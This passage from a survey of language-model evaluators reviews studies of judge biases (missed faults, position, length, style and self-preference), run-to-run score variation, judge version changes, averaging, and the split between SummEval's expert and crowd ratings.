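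The table shows how often GPT-4 Turbo, as the judge, reacted to each kind of change. In the first three rows, a changed score counts as a reaction. In the last row, where the judge had the unaltered answer as a reference, anything less than full marks counts.

| Prompt | Writing faults | Wrong or missing facts | Instructions not followed | Reasoning errors | Harmless changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
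| Score only | 27% | 33% | 29% | 78% | 17% |
| Explanation, then score | 43% | 46% | 43% | 75% | 29% |
| Rubric, explanation, then score | 15% | 27% | 20% | 67% | 4% |
| Original answer as reference | 74% | 89% | 51% | 96% | 37% |

With the score-only prompt, the judge missed more than half of the faults. It missed 94% of answers that lacked an essential fact, 90% of those with events in the wrong order, 89% of those with spelling mistakes and 70% of those with wrong numbers. But it missed only 14% of incoherent answers and 19% of answers with calculation errors.

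Doddapaneni and colleagues conclude that simple prompts find more faults than prompts with rubrics, but the last column of the table makes this less clear. Asking for an explanation raised the judge's rate of reaction to factual faults by 13 percentage points, but it also raised the rate for harmless changes by 12, so the main effect was that the judge reacted more often to both. With the rubric, the judge reacted to fewer factual faults but to hardly any harmless changes. The difference between the two rates was 23 points, compared with 16 for the score-only prompt. The rubric prompt also used a scale from 1 to 3, which leaves little room to deduct for a small fault, and a scale from 1 to 5 helped slightly.

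The explanations themselves sometimes named the fault while the score stayed the same. Counting those cases as detections improved the results only a little.

A reference helped far more, at least with facts and writing. However, this test overstates the benefit because the faulty answers were made by editing the reference itself, while users normally have a reference in different words, or none. BLEU scores would also have fallen for practically every faulty answer here, since any edit reduces the overlap with the original, but they would have fallen for the harmless paraphrases too. Similarly, Llama 3 70B with a reference gave less than full marks to at least 95% of the faulty answers in every category, but also to 87% of the harmless ones. Prometheus 2, the only specially trained judge in the study, gave full marks to 62% of answers with factual faults and to only 38% of harmless variants.

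GPT-4 Turbo also compared each faulty answer with the original, in both orders. With the simplest prompt, it preferred the faulty answer both times in 30 of the 1,884 pairs. In 25 of those, the faulty answer made an unjustified assumption about the request, which perhaps made it look more helpful. When GPT-4 Turbo missed a fault, it usually declared a tie or changed its verdict with the order. Ties do less harm than preferences for the faulty answer when a developer averages over many answers, but they don't help someone choosing between two.

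These judges are now old, and Popov and colleagues' results for 2026 suggest that error detection has improved. GPT-5.4 marked translation errors about as well as a single expert, though the researchers did not plant the errors. Small judges still overlook serious mistakes. In *Can LLM Reasoning Be Trusted?*, Nagarkar, Bogachev and Sharoff (2026) had three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters grade answers to statistics questions, with the correct solution in the prompt. In one question, a gambler starts with $50 in a fair game and stops at $0 or $200. The chance of reaching $200 is 0.25. One answer used an invalid method and got 0.05, but the DeepSeek judge still gave it 3.5 out of 5 each for correctness, explanation and reasoning.

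Even so, the judges agreed with human marks more closely than metrics that compare texts did. Their Kendall correlations ranged from 0.30 to 0.54, compared with 0.10 for BLEU and 0.02 for BERTScore.

### When one fault lowers every score

UniEval and G-Eval score qualities such as coherence and fluency separately, which suggests that a user can see what is wrong with a text. Hu, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLM-based Evaluators Confusing NLG Quality Criteria?*, tested whether the scores are really separate. They took 1,000 good texts, including summaries of news and conversations, and made 18 edited versions of each. Each edit targeted one quality and was meant to leave unrelated qualities unchanged. For example, a misspelled summary should lose marks for grammar and fluency but not for how much information it contains. Forty human annotators checked a sample, and when they had detailed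 definitions of the qualities, their judgments matched these expectations 94% of the time.

The table shows how far GPT-3.5's average scores fell on a five-point scale.

| Edit | Fluency | Coherence | Informativeness | No contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spelling mistakes | 3.27 | 1.16 | 0.61 | 1.22 |
| Sentences in a different order | 0.17 | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.14 |
| One sentence deleted | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.05 |
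| Facts that conflict with the source | 2.80 | 2.91 | 2.52 | 3.68 |

Conflicting facts lowered a summary's fluency score almost as much as its contradiction score, even though a false statement can be perfectly fluent. Faults in coherence and informativeness, by contrast, barely lowered even the scores they were meant to lower. One edited summary opened with Josh's plan to call Brian and explained only at the end that Josh wants to buy a tablet. Such reordering lowered the coherence score by 0.15 points on average.

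Two differences between the tests may explain the large drop for spelling here and GPT-4 Turbo's failure to notice spelling mistakes in chatbot answers. The mistakes were more concentrated in the example that Hu and colleagues print, which has five misspelled words in a three-sentence summary, while the chatbot answers were long. Hu and colleagues' prompt also named the quality to be judged.

When an edit damaged a quality of the text, GPT-4 lowered its score for that quality more reliably than GPT-3.5 did, but it was worse at leaving its other scores unchanged. Prometheus did worst on both and hardly distinguished between qualities. Detailed definitions of the qualities made little difference, and the same pattern appeared when the prompt contained no criterion. Hu and colleagues conclude that grammar and contradiction affect these models' scores whatever the prompt specifies.

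They tried several remedies. They told the judge to consider only the stated criterion, had it list relevant problems before scoring, had it check its own evaluation, and added definitions of the other qualities. Some helped somewhat, but none had a consistently large effect.

This affects how to interpret the correlations on SummEval, because a judge that lowers every score when it finds one serious fault can still give fluency scores that correlate with human fluency ratings, since bad systems tend to be bad in several ways at once. Hu and colleagues found signs that GPT-3.5 does this on SummEval, where its scores for the four dimensions correlated with one another more strongly than the experts' scores did.

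The 2025 AutoMin results and the internal features that Haldar and colleagues found suggest that newer models may distinguish better between qualities of a text. Neither study deliberately added errors to the texts, so they don't show whether a false statement still lowers the fluency score a current evaluator gives.

### Order of presentation

Many judges that compare two texts favour one because of its position. In 2023, Zheng and colleagues tested this by having judges compare pairs of similar answers, both written by GPT-3.5, in each order. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and an early version of Claude in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured the first answer.

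The chatbot test also measures the effect of answer order, using pairs in which one answer is known to be better. By Doddapaneni and colleagues' counts, GPT-4 Turbo's verdict changed with the order in 22% of the pairs. Random variation between runs explains some of these changes, but a judge that recognised the better answer would have chosen it both times.

The usual remedy for position bias is to count only verdicts that stay the same when the answers are swapped, which requires judging each pair twice. *Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (2023) also has the judge write an explanation before its scores, several times in each order. However, explanation alone does not seem to be enough. When GPT-4 Turbo wrote an explanation before comparing two chatbot answers, the share of valid verdicts that changed with the order rose from 22% to 36%. Zheng and colleagues had more success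 with worked examples in the prompt, which raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5%, although they warn that greater consistency does not necessarily mean greater accuracy.

Evidence that newer models favour the first answer is mixed. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, had two small OpenAI models compare each of 29 pairs of good answers 50 times. With GPT-4o-mini, the answer labelled as first won most of the comparisons for 21 of the 29 pairs, which is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.024). With GPT-4.1-mini, it did so for 17, which could easily be chance.

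Even the first result is hard to interpret, because it is unclear whether the verdict labels refer to positions or to answers. Yagubyan describes the order of the answers as random in each trial, yet the verdict was the same all 50 times on about three questions in ten. If the labels refer to positions, the judge must have chosen the same position every time on those questions, whichever answer was there. If they refer to answers, the majorities show which answers the judge preferred and can't be used to measure position bias.

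*On the Position Bias of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that position effects were strongest in models with fewer than 32 billion parameters and almost disappeared when models reasoned at length before answering. The study appears to concern the order of answer options and the placement of information in a prompt, so it is only indirect evidence that the same holds when models judge pairs of texts. Swapping the order of each pair is still a sensible precaution, because the extra work is small compared with the harm of a wrong ranking.

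The order of candidates can bias an evaluator only when it compares them with each other. BLEU, ROUGE, UniEval and G-Eval score one candidate at a time, so order can't affect their scores.

### Length

Longer texts often contain more useful information, so a preference for them isn't necessarily a bias. To test for length bias, a researcher has to add length without adding content. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers that contained numbered lists and put a reworded copy of each list in front of the original. GPT-3.5 and an early version of Claude rated the padded answer better in 91% of cases, but GPT-4 did so in only 9%.

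The best-known remedy for length bias corrects the results afterwards. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) developed it in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 model compares each chatbot's answers with those of a fixed baseline. They fit a statistical model that predicts the judge's choice from which chatbot wrote the answer, how difficult the request is and the difference in length between the two answers. They then use the model to calculate what the result would have been if both answers had been equally long.

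Before the correction for answer length, the same GPT-4 model won 22.9% of its comparisons when told to be concise and 64.3% when told to give as much detail as possible. Afterwards, the range was 41.9% to 51.6%. The correction also raised the Spearman correlation with a ranking based on human votes from 0.94 to 0.98. However, it can overcorrect if longer answers win because they contain more of what the user wanted.

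Results from the German law exams suggest that a current judge with detailed criteria does not automatically reward length. Nagl and colleagues found that GPT-5.4-mini gave many answers of more than 2,000 words, mostly from the strongest models, half marks or less both for applying the law to the facts and for depth. They did not vary length on its own, so a smaller bias toward long answers could remain. Narayanan's correction for length showed that summary length explains little of Qwen's preference for some systems over others on SummEval.

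Overlap metrics have length biases too, but these are visible in their formulas, and a user can predict them without running an experiment.

### Style

Some of the edits by Hu and colleagues test the effect of style by changing a text's wording but keeping its content. One edit inverts sentences, so that "He doesn't know which brand he should choose" becomes "which brand he should choose, he doesn't know". GPT-3.5's fluency scores fell by 1.30 points after this edit, which is reasonable, but its scores for informativeness and faithfulness to the source also fell, by 0.36 and 0.31, although the facts were the same. Putting sentences in the passive lowered those two scores by less, 0.14 and 0.11 points. The bias is modest compared with the drop for a false fact.

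Style influences a judge more when the judge can't check the substance. *Style Wins, Substance Loses* (2026) examines language models that judge scientific ideas, which have no reference answer and often no result yet. Its benchmark presents the same idea in several styles and measures how the scores, the rankings and the choice of the best ideas change. The results show that style alone can bias the evaluation. To counter this, the paper proposes a separate module that describes a text's style and adds guidance to the judge's prompt so that the judge can discount that style.

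BLEU and ROUGE are also sensitive to style, since they give higher scores to text that shares the reference's wording. A language-model evaluator does not need particular words to match, but it may still prefer a certain style. This preference is harder to predict than the style ROUGE favors, which a user can see from the reference. If the evaluator prefers a style similar to its own, related models have an advantage.

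### Self-preference

In the original G-Eval paper, Liu and colleagues raised the concern that the metric may favor text written by language models. They took pairs of news summaries, one by a freelance writer and one by GPT-3.5, that people had already compared, and grouped them by whether people preferred the human summary, preferred GPT-3.5's or rated the two equally good. G-Eval with GPT-4 gave GPT-3.5's summaries the higher average score in all three groups, including the one where people had preferred the human summary.

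This apparent bias may have another explanation. The human raters' alpha on these comparisons was only 0.07, so a summary could land in the "human preferred" group largely by chance. GPT-3.5's summaries could have been slightly better overall, in which case an unbiased judge would also favour them in every group. G-Eval's scores did partly match human preferences, since it scored the human summaries higher in the group where people preferred them than in the group where they did not. Liu and colleagues call the experiment preliminary. They also warn that models trained on such scores may learn the evaluator's preferences instead of learning to write better.

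In another 2022 paper, *On the Limitations of Reference-Free Evaluations of Generated Text*, Deutsch, Dror and Roth give a theoretical reason to expect self-preference from evaluators that work without references. Such an evaluator is in effect a model of good output, so one could also use it to generate text by searching for the output with the highest score. No other text can score higher, even a better one by another system or a person. The evaluator therefore gives higher scores to systems that resemble it, and the problem grows as the systems under test become better than the evaluator.

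The argument applies most directly to BARTScore, which measures the probability the evaluating model assigns to a candidate. To test this, He and colleagues trained two sizes of BART and two of T5 on CNN/DailyMail, had each model write summaries, and then used each to score the summaries of all four. Scores closer to zero are better.

| Summaries by | BART-base as evaluator | BART-large as evaluator | T5-small as evaluator | T5-base as evaluator |
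|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART-base | −0.270 | −0.357 | −0.359 | −0.335 |
| BART-large | −0.361 | −0.278 | −0.397 | −0.344 |
| T5-small | −0.367 | −0.390 | −0.227 | −0.331 |
| T5-base | −0.392 | −0.389 | −0.362 | −0.226 |

Every model gives its own summaries the best score. They can't all be right, so this shows bias even without human ratings. The preference for models from the same family is weaker. Three of the four models rank the other size of their own family second, though for T5-base the margin is tiny. A similar test with GPT-2 shows that this bias can change a ranking. The smallest GPT-2 model scored its own writing above the largest model's, while an outside model, OPT, ranked the largest first.

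He and colleagues found less of this bias in a version of BARTScore that uses references. They recommend that users avoid scoring a system with the model it is built on, or at least report a reference-based metric as well. References aren't neutral either, as ROUGE's low scores for GPT-3's news summaries showed.

G-Eval doesn't use the candidate's probability, so the argument applies less directly to prompted judges, though familiarity may still influence them. Murugadoss and colleagues found that a text's probability tracked human ratings on SummEval about as well as a prompted judge's scores did. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) found that models such as GPT-4 and Llama 2 could to some extent distinguish their own summaries from those of other models and people. To look for a cause of self-preference, they fine-tuned models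 to become better or worse at this. The better a model recognised its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them. This is evidence that recognition contributes to the preference, though fine-tuning may also change other things about a model.

A judge's preference for its own text is a bias only if the text's quality doesn't justify it, so measuring the bias requires an independent assessment of quality. Zheng and colleagues used human votes. GPT-4 gave its own answers a win rate about 10 percentage points higher than people did, and Claude gave its own a win rate about 25 points higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and GPT-4 and Claude also favoured some rival models. Zheng and colleagues considered the data too limited to determine whether the models were biased toward their own answers.

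The German law exams allow a similar check with models from 2026. Nagl and colleagues had six judges from five developers rank the same 12 systems. The other five judges' rankings had Spearman correlations of 0.92 to 0.97 with the ranking by the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, so replacing it with a judge from another company would have changed the ranking little in this case. The rankings would have differed more if each judge had strongly favoured its own developer's systems.

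Agreement between judges can't rule out a bias they all share, such as one toward machine-written text, but human grades can help check for it. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.4-mini scored answers that people wrote with AI assistance 15.7 points higher than answers they wrote alone. When human reviewers graded a smaller set without knowing how the answers were written, the gap was about 14 points. The model may have scored AI-assisted answers slightly too high, but the difference between the two gaps is tiny compared with the average spread of 24 points between reviewers of the same answer.

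Nagl and colleagues also argue against self-preference by noting that the judge's correlation with human grades was lower on answers written entirely by language models, 0.64 compared with 0.76. This argument is weaker, because a bonus of five points for every machine-written answer would not change the correlation, and a bonus that varied from answer to answer would lower it. Only 15 of the graded answers came from language models alone, too few to measure a small bonus. A better test would compare the average scores that judges and people give to many answers from each developer's models, on a task where human graders agree well enough to show which answers are better.

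## Repeated-run studies: how much scores vary

Running an evaluator repeatedly can reveal random variation in its scores, but not a bias that shifts them the same way every time. Scores from many language-model judges vary between runs. Most prompted judges write their score as text, and the program samples each token according to the model's probabilities. If a judge gives "3" a probability of 0.6 and "4" a probability of 0.3, the same summary will get a 3 on about 60% of runs and a 4 on about 30%. ROUGE gives the same score every time if the software and settings stay the same. BERTScore and UniEval nearly do, since they calculate their scores from a fixed model without random sampling.

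A judge's scores can also change when someone rewords the prompt, chooses another model, or keeps using a service whose owner has replaced the underlying model. Measuring these effects separately helps because repeating the same call averages out only random variation.

### The same judge, run again

Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025), in *Rating Roulette*, ran three open models as judges, three times each, with identical prompts and settings. On SummaC, a collection of six datasets, the judges labelled summaries as consistent or inconsistent with their articles. On MT-Bench, they picked the better of two chatbot conversations or declared a tie. In the table, alpha measures how well a judge's three runs agree with each other. Accuracy is for SummaC and is the average of the accuracies on the two labels.

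| Judge | Alpha, SummaC | Alpha, MT-Bench | Accuracy, one run | Accuracy, majority of three | Accuracy, no sampling |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1, 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 | 59.1% | 61.4% | 58.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled | 0.63 | 0.51 | 69.8% | 72.3% | 69.3% |
| Qwen 3, 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 | 79.4% | 80.6% | 79.2% |

With two labels, two runs would disagree by chance at most half the time. Llama's alpha of 0.33 therefore means that two of its runs disagreed on at most about a third of the summaries, and Qwen's alpha of 0.79 means that two of its runs disagreed on at most 11%. On MT-Bench, even Qwen gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the pairs.

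Taking the majority label raised accuracy by one to three points. Switching off sampling, so that the model always picks the most probable token, made the labels repeatable but no better. The resulting drops were no larger than the standard deviation between single runs, though Haldar and Hockenmaier describe them as a loss of performance.

On SummEval, repeated fluency scores from each of the three judges agreed poorly, while the DeepSeek and Qwen models scored coherence and consistency quite steadily. The alpha for fluency may be low partly because alpha falls when nearly all scores are the same. An older study, *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (Stureborg, Alikaniotis and Suhara, 2024), found that GPT-4's repeated scores on these summaries agreed less (alpha of 0.587) than scores from different human raters (0.659).

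In Yagubyan's 50 repeated comparisons of 29 pairs of good answers, this variation was uneven across pairs. On average, 13.6% of a judge's verdicts on a pair differed from its majority verdict, but the medians for the two judges were only 4% and 6%. Eight of the 29 pairs had a rate above 20% with each judge. At a rate of 20%, two single runs will disagree about 32% of the time (2 × 0.2 × 0.8). Some of this variation may come from position bias, because the order of the answers was random in each trial.

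Setting the temperature to zero turns off sampling, but a hosted model may still give different answers across runs, probably because of rounding differences that depend on how the service groups its requests. In Yagubyan's tests, a temperature of zero reduced the average rate from 13.3% to 2.8% for GPT-4o-mini, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for GPT-4.1-mini.

*Behind Aggregate Scores* (Yorke, 2026) found much more variation at temperature zero. A fixed version of GPT-4.1 compared two chatbots' answers to 500 requests, judging every pair in both orders. Three identical runs gave the first chatbot overall scores of 52.8, 54.0 and 53.5 out of 100. Between two runs, however, an average of 21.2% of requests changed from a win to a tie or a loss, or the reverse. Of the 105 requests that changed between the first two runs, 56 moved towards one chatbot and 49 towards the other, so the changes nearly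 cancelled out in the total.

Most changes occur when the judge rates the two texts as nearly equal. In Yorke's data, 43% of requests that were tied in a separate run changed outcome, compared with about 5% of those with a clear winner. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) reports the same pattern for a model that estimates the probability that an answer meets a rubric item. Over five passes on one dataset, about 3% of its verdicts changed at least once, and all of these had an average probability between 0.4 and 0.6.

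Dalerci, Michael and colleagues (2026) tested repeatability in *MÖVE*, a benchmark of 39 models for the German public sector. They ran GPT-4o mini as judge ten times on 200 texts per task, with the temperature at zero and a fixed random seed. The 95% intervals for the average scores were 0.009 to 0.021 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. The models' combined scores for summarisation range from 0.46 to 0.78, so the judge easily separates good models from bad ones. But neighbouring models are on average less than 0.01 apart, so their order could change on a rerun. Dalerci and colleagues advise reading the ranking as broad tiers.

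### Rewording the prompt

Yagubyan wrote a second prompt with the same meaning and tested both prompts on ten pairs with two judges. The majority verdict changed in five of the 20 combinations of pair and judge. Each majority came from only 20 trials, though, so on close pairs some of the changes could have happened without any rewording.

Yorke's study deals with this problem by repeating each set-up and subtracting the average disagreement between identical runs. The last column of the table gives the remainder in percentage points.

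| Change to the judge's instructions | Change in overall score | Requests with a new outcome | Excess over reruns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mention that the task is coding assistance | +0.5 | 23.3% | 3.8 |
| Put accuracy first | −0.5 | 26.9% | 6.7 |
| Give only the verdict | −4.1 | 41.6% | 28.2 |

The first two changes had little effect beyond the existing random variation. The third had a large effect, but it also removed the instructions to write a reference answer and check for errors, so it changed more than the wording. The judge became far more consistent, with only 5.6% of outcomes changing on a rerun, but the share of ties rose from 18.5% to 43.5%. Some of the added consistency may come from the judge distinguishing less between answers, which a developer could easily mistake for an improvement.

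### Choosing another judge

Even after 50 votes each, Yagubyan's two OpenAI judges chose the same answer in only 22 of 29 pairs (Cohen's kappa 0.51). In an earlier round of Yorke's experiment, replacing GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash moved the overall score by only 0.2 points but changed the outcome for 38.3% of requests, about twice as many as rerunning GPT-4.1 did. Weighted kappa was 0.76 between runs of GPT-4.1 and 0.44 to 0.55 between GPT-4.1, Gemini and Claude Sonnet 4.5.

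Dalerci and colleagues had GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.3 and Mistral-Large-3 score the same 200 texts on each measure. The standard deviation of scores was two to four times as large between judges as between repeated runs of one judge, and agreement between judges (alpha) ranged from 0.42 to 0.68. For factual correctness, alpha was 0.68 for answers to questions but 0.55 for summaries, perhaps because a source can be summarized fairly in more ways than a question can be answered correctly.

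Some of the disagreement comes from different standards. GPT-4o mini gave the lowest of the three judges' scores for faithfulness to the source on 90% of samples. It tended to require that the source state a causal link outright, while Llama accepted a reasonable inference. The judges also ranked the texts differently, so rescaling their scores would not fully reconcile them.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, estimated how much each source of variation contributes to the uncertainty of an average score. On a safety benchmark with three judges, differences in the judges' overall strictness accounted for 43.8% of the variance. Differences in how their strictness changed from text to text added 16.7%, and from prompt to prompt 12.4%. Random variation between runs contributed less than 0.5%, because averaging over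 141 responses had largely cancelled it out. These shares are rough because there were only three judges, but reporting only the variation between reruns would have missed nearly all the uncertainty here.

### When the model behind the judge changes

Updating a judge to a newer version may also change its scores. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, Zhang and Yang (2026) had old and new versions of three open models score the same research proposals. Qwen 3.6 was more lenient than Qwen 3.5 by about a third of a standard deviation. Gemma 4 was stricter than Gemma 3 on a specially built test set, but the two did not clearly differ on ordinary proposals.

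The third update, from Mistral-Small 3.1 to 3.2, was much worse. Version 3.2 gave 93% of 300 proposals the same score, and 59% of the proposals that version 3.1 had placed in the top 30% were no longer there. The new version still wrote specific comments on each proposal. When asked only to list defects, it found more in flawed proposals than in sound ones, which the old version had failed to do. It failed at turning that assessment into a score. Rewording the prompt partly restored the spread of scores, and the scores did not collapse in this way when the two versions judged code reviews.

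Zhang and Yang distinguish between a shift of the whole scale, a change in the order of the texts, and a loss of resolution, as happened with Mistral. A simple correction can undo a shift, but no formula applied to the new scores can recover lost distinctions between texts. Mistral's average score showed only that the new version was more lenient, not that it had lost resolution. Even for Qwen, which mainly shifted, 37% of the texts in the top 30% changed. Part of that turnover is presumably random, because both versions sampled their answers.

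Users can keep an old version of an open model, but the owner of a hosted model can change it without changing its name. *Who Drifted* (2026) studies how to tell whether a change in scores comes from the judge or from the system it evaluates. It simulates a silent update by changing the judge's prompt to include instructions to be strict. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026), a study of essay scoring, checked for such changes by having every judge score the same 12 essays at the start, middle and end of data collection. Because the essays stayed the same, a clear change in their scores would have suggested that the judge had changed. One judge failed this check because its provider withdrew access between the Portuguese and English parts of the study.

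Withdrawing a hosted model can make a study impossible to repeat. Sarkar (2026), in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?*, ranked eight hosted models on how consistently they extracted the structure of prompts, a different task from judging text. Within ten weeks, four of the eight were no longer available. Sarkar could still check and correct the analysis from the saved raw outputs, but nobody can run the full experiment again. By contrast, a researcher with the original ROUGE package and the old summaries can still reproduce a score from 2004.

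### Stable and wrong

A judge that always gives an answer the same score may still be wrong. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models score 300 answers three times each on a scale from 0 to 100. Nine people scored the same answers, and their ratings agreed unusually closely, with an average correlation of 0.97 between pairs of raters.

| | Llama 3, 8B | Qwen2.5, 7B |
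|---|---|---|
| Same score in all three runs | 97.3% | 92.3% |
| Standard deviation between runs | 0.28 points | 0.40 points |
| Pearson correlation with the human average | 0.28 | 0.34 |
| Average score minus human average | +23.0 points | +9.5 points |

Llama's scores varied less from run to run but agreed less with human ratings. Llama must have overrated some answers much more than others, because a uniform leniency of 23 points would not have lowered the correlation. It repeated these errors on every run. On mathematics questions, its correlation with the human ratings was 0.03.

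The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by current standards, and both judges are small, so the size of these errors is weak evidence about the best judges of 2026. But the distinction applies to any evaluator, including ROUGE, which makes the same mistakes on every run.

### Averaging and voting

Suppose that a judge's score is the right score plus a fixed bias b and a random error with standard deviation s, independent from run to run. The average of k runs still has the bias b, but its random error falls to s/√k. The typical total error, as a root mean square, is

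√(b² + s²/k).

Repeated scores in Yagubyan's study had a standard deviation of about 0.6 on a 10-point scale. The errors below assume that value and a made-up bias of 0.5.

| Runs averaged | Random error | Bias | Total error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| 4 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.58 |
| 16 | 0.15 | 0.50 | 0.52 |
| 100 | 0.06 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

The first few runs reduce error the most, but no number of runs brings the total error below 0.50. For Tiwari's Llama judge, averaging three runs reduces random error from 0.28 points to 0.16, but the scores remain 23 points too high.

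Majority voting has a similar limit. If each run has a probability p of being right about a text, a majority of three is right with probability p³ + 3p²(1 − p). At p = 0.8 this is 0.90, but at p = 0.4 it is only 0.35, so voting makes the judge worse on texts it usually gets wrong. That helps explain why taking the majority of three runs improved Haldar and Hockenmaier's judges so little.

More votes mainly show the judge's own usual verdict. In Yagubyan's data, a single vote matched the majority of 50 about 87% of the time. Reaching 90% agreement took three votes, and reaching 95% took 11. For the 15 least stable pairs, reaching 90% took 15 votes, and even 50 were not enough for 95%.

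Averaging can also separate tied scores, as G-Eval does by averaging 20 samples. Stureborg and colleagues found that averaging ten GPT-4 scores on a 1-to-5 scale raised the correlation with SummEval's experts (Kendall's τ) from 0.339 to 0.397. On a 1-to-10 scale, however, averaging lowered it from 0.428 to 0.389. The single scores used a temperature of zero and the averages a temperature of one, so the effect of averaging is hard to separate from the effect of temperature.

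To reduce errors that come from one prompt or one judge, a developer has to average over several prompts and judges. Leaving out the interactions between these factors, Messing's formula for the variance of an average score is

σ²(text)/N + σ²(prompt)/V + σ²(judge)/M + σ²(run)/(N·V·M·R),

for N texts, V prompts, M judges and R repeated runs. Adding texts or runs shrinks the first and last terms but does nothing to the prompt and judge terms. With more data, an interval based on one prompt and one judge becomes narrower without moving closer to the result that other prompts and judges would give. In Messing's simulation with chatbot comparisons, such intervals were supposed to contain the average over all three judges and five prompts 95% of the time. With 2,000 comparisons, they did so only 78% of the time.

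On the safety benchmark, Messing projects that using three prompts and three judges would cut the standard error by 49% but require nine calls per text instead of one. Using five prompts and eight repeated runs with the same three judges would require 120 calls per text and cut the error by only another 5%. On the chatbot comparisons, averaging ratings over three judges and five prompts raised agreement with human votes from 67.0% to 72.5%. For direct comparisons of two answers, agreement rose less, from 68.3% to 69.6%. Averaging would not remove any bias that all the judges share.

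## Whose ratings count: studies of the human yardstick

Averaging can make an evaluator's scores steadier, but researchers can tell whether the scores are right only by comparing them with human ratings. For SummEval, most researchers use the ratings of its three experts rather than its five crowd workers, and this choice heavily affects how good an evaluator appears.

### One judge, two panels

Narayanan calculated the Pearson correlation, over all the summaries, between a single set of scores from the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 and each panel's average ratings.

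| Comparison | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 with the experts | 0.568 | 0.605 | 0.433 | 0.594 |
| Qwen2.5 with the crowd workers | 0.030 | 0.025 | 0.028 | 0.073 |
| Experts with the crowd workers | 0.040 | 0.006 | 0.052 | 0.072 |
| One crowd worker with the other four | 0.627 | 0.628 | 0.618 | 0.613 |

The experts' averages predict the crowd's ratings no better than Qwen's scores do. Even a judge that reproduced the experts' averages exactly would correlate with the crowd at 0.07 or less, so the low correlations aren't evidence of a weakness in Qwen in particular.

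Results for smaller versions of Qwen2.5 support this. The table gives averages over the four dimensions, with sizes in billions of parameters.

| Size of judge | 0.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 7 | 14 | 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with the experts | 0.133 | 0.405 | 0.321 | 0.484 | 0.489 | 0.550 |
| Correlation with the crowd workers | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0.052 | 0.053 | 0.035 | 0.039 |

Agreement with the experts is four times as high for a judge 64 times as large, but agreement with the crowd is no better. The dip at 3 billion parameters comes from coherence, fluency and relevance. Narayanan attributes the dip to the model's sensitivity to the prompt, but this is a guess because the study used only one prompt template.

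The correlations of about 0.5 that UniEval, G-Eval and later judges reached on SummEval therefore measure agreement with three particular people. Narayanan tested no overlap metrics, so it is unknown whether ROUGE would agree with the crowd panel any less than a language model does.

### What the crowd's ratings reflect

The crowd workers agreed with one another, which they would not have done if they had clicked at random. Each worker's scores correlate at over 0.6 with the average of the other four. On relevance, that is slightly higher than the agreement among the experts (0.595).

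Differences between systems account for a sizeable part of the variation in the experts' ratings, and Narayanan calculated the same share for the crowd workers' ratings. Even random scores would give the 16 systems slightly different averages, so the share is never exactly zero. Narayanan shuffled the scores 2,000 times and recalculated the share each time to see how large it would be by chance. The same calculation can be used to measure how much of the variation comes from differences between the 100 articles.

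| Share of variation | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Between systems, experts | 30.0% | 33.9% | 24.2% | 17.9% | 0.9% |
| Between systems, crowd workers | 0.6% | 1.0% | 1.2% | 1.2% | 0.9% |
| Between articles, experts | 14.4% | 5.4% | 8.9% | 23.2% | 6.2% |
| Between articles, crowd workers | 12.8% | 15.5% | 10.9% | 15.2% | 6.2% |

The crowd's ratings show no detectable relation to which system wrote a summary. They do vary with the article, so the workers may have responded partly to the story rather than to how well a system had summarised it. A developer who used these ratings to choose between systems would be choosing more or less at random, even though the raters agreed with one another. Consistent with this, *Evaluating Small Language Models for News Summarization* (2025) finds that individual experts' rankings of the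 systems on relevance agree much more closely than those of individual crowd workers.

Summary length doesn't explain the split between crowd and expert ratings, because the crowd's ratings barely correlate with it. A halo effect, in which raters form one overall impression and repeat it on every dimension, can't explain the split either, because the crowd's overall impression correlates with the experts' at only 0.07. Fabbri and colleagues noticed that the crowd's scores looked much alike across dimensions, and Haldar and colleagues describe them as almost interchangeable. The effect is milder in Narayanan's figures, with an average correlation between dimensions of 0.54 for the crowd and 0.44 for the experts.

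The two panels had the same instructions, but the crowd workers rated only once and anonymously, without the experts' second round. Narayanan therefore can't separate the effect of the procedure from that of the raters.

The numbers would also fit a clerical error that attached the crowd's scores to the wrong summaries of the right articles. The workers would still agree with one another and the scores would still vary by article, but all information about the systems would be lost. Narayanan reports no sign of such an error. However, the main statistical check on the data, which reproduces published values of Krippendorff's alpha, could not detect it, because alpha only compares scores recorded for the same summary.

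### Which panel is right?

Narayanan's study can't resolve this question, and Narayanan warns against treating the crowd's work as poor. Fabbri and colleagues had screened the workers, restricted the task to native English speakers and paid an average of $12 an hour. The experts' ratings are clearly more useful for ranking the systems, though, because the crowd's ratings give no basis for doing so.

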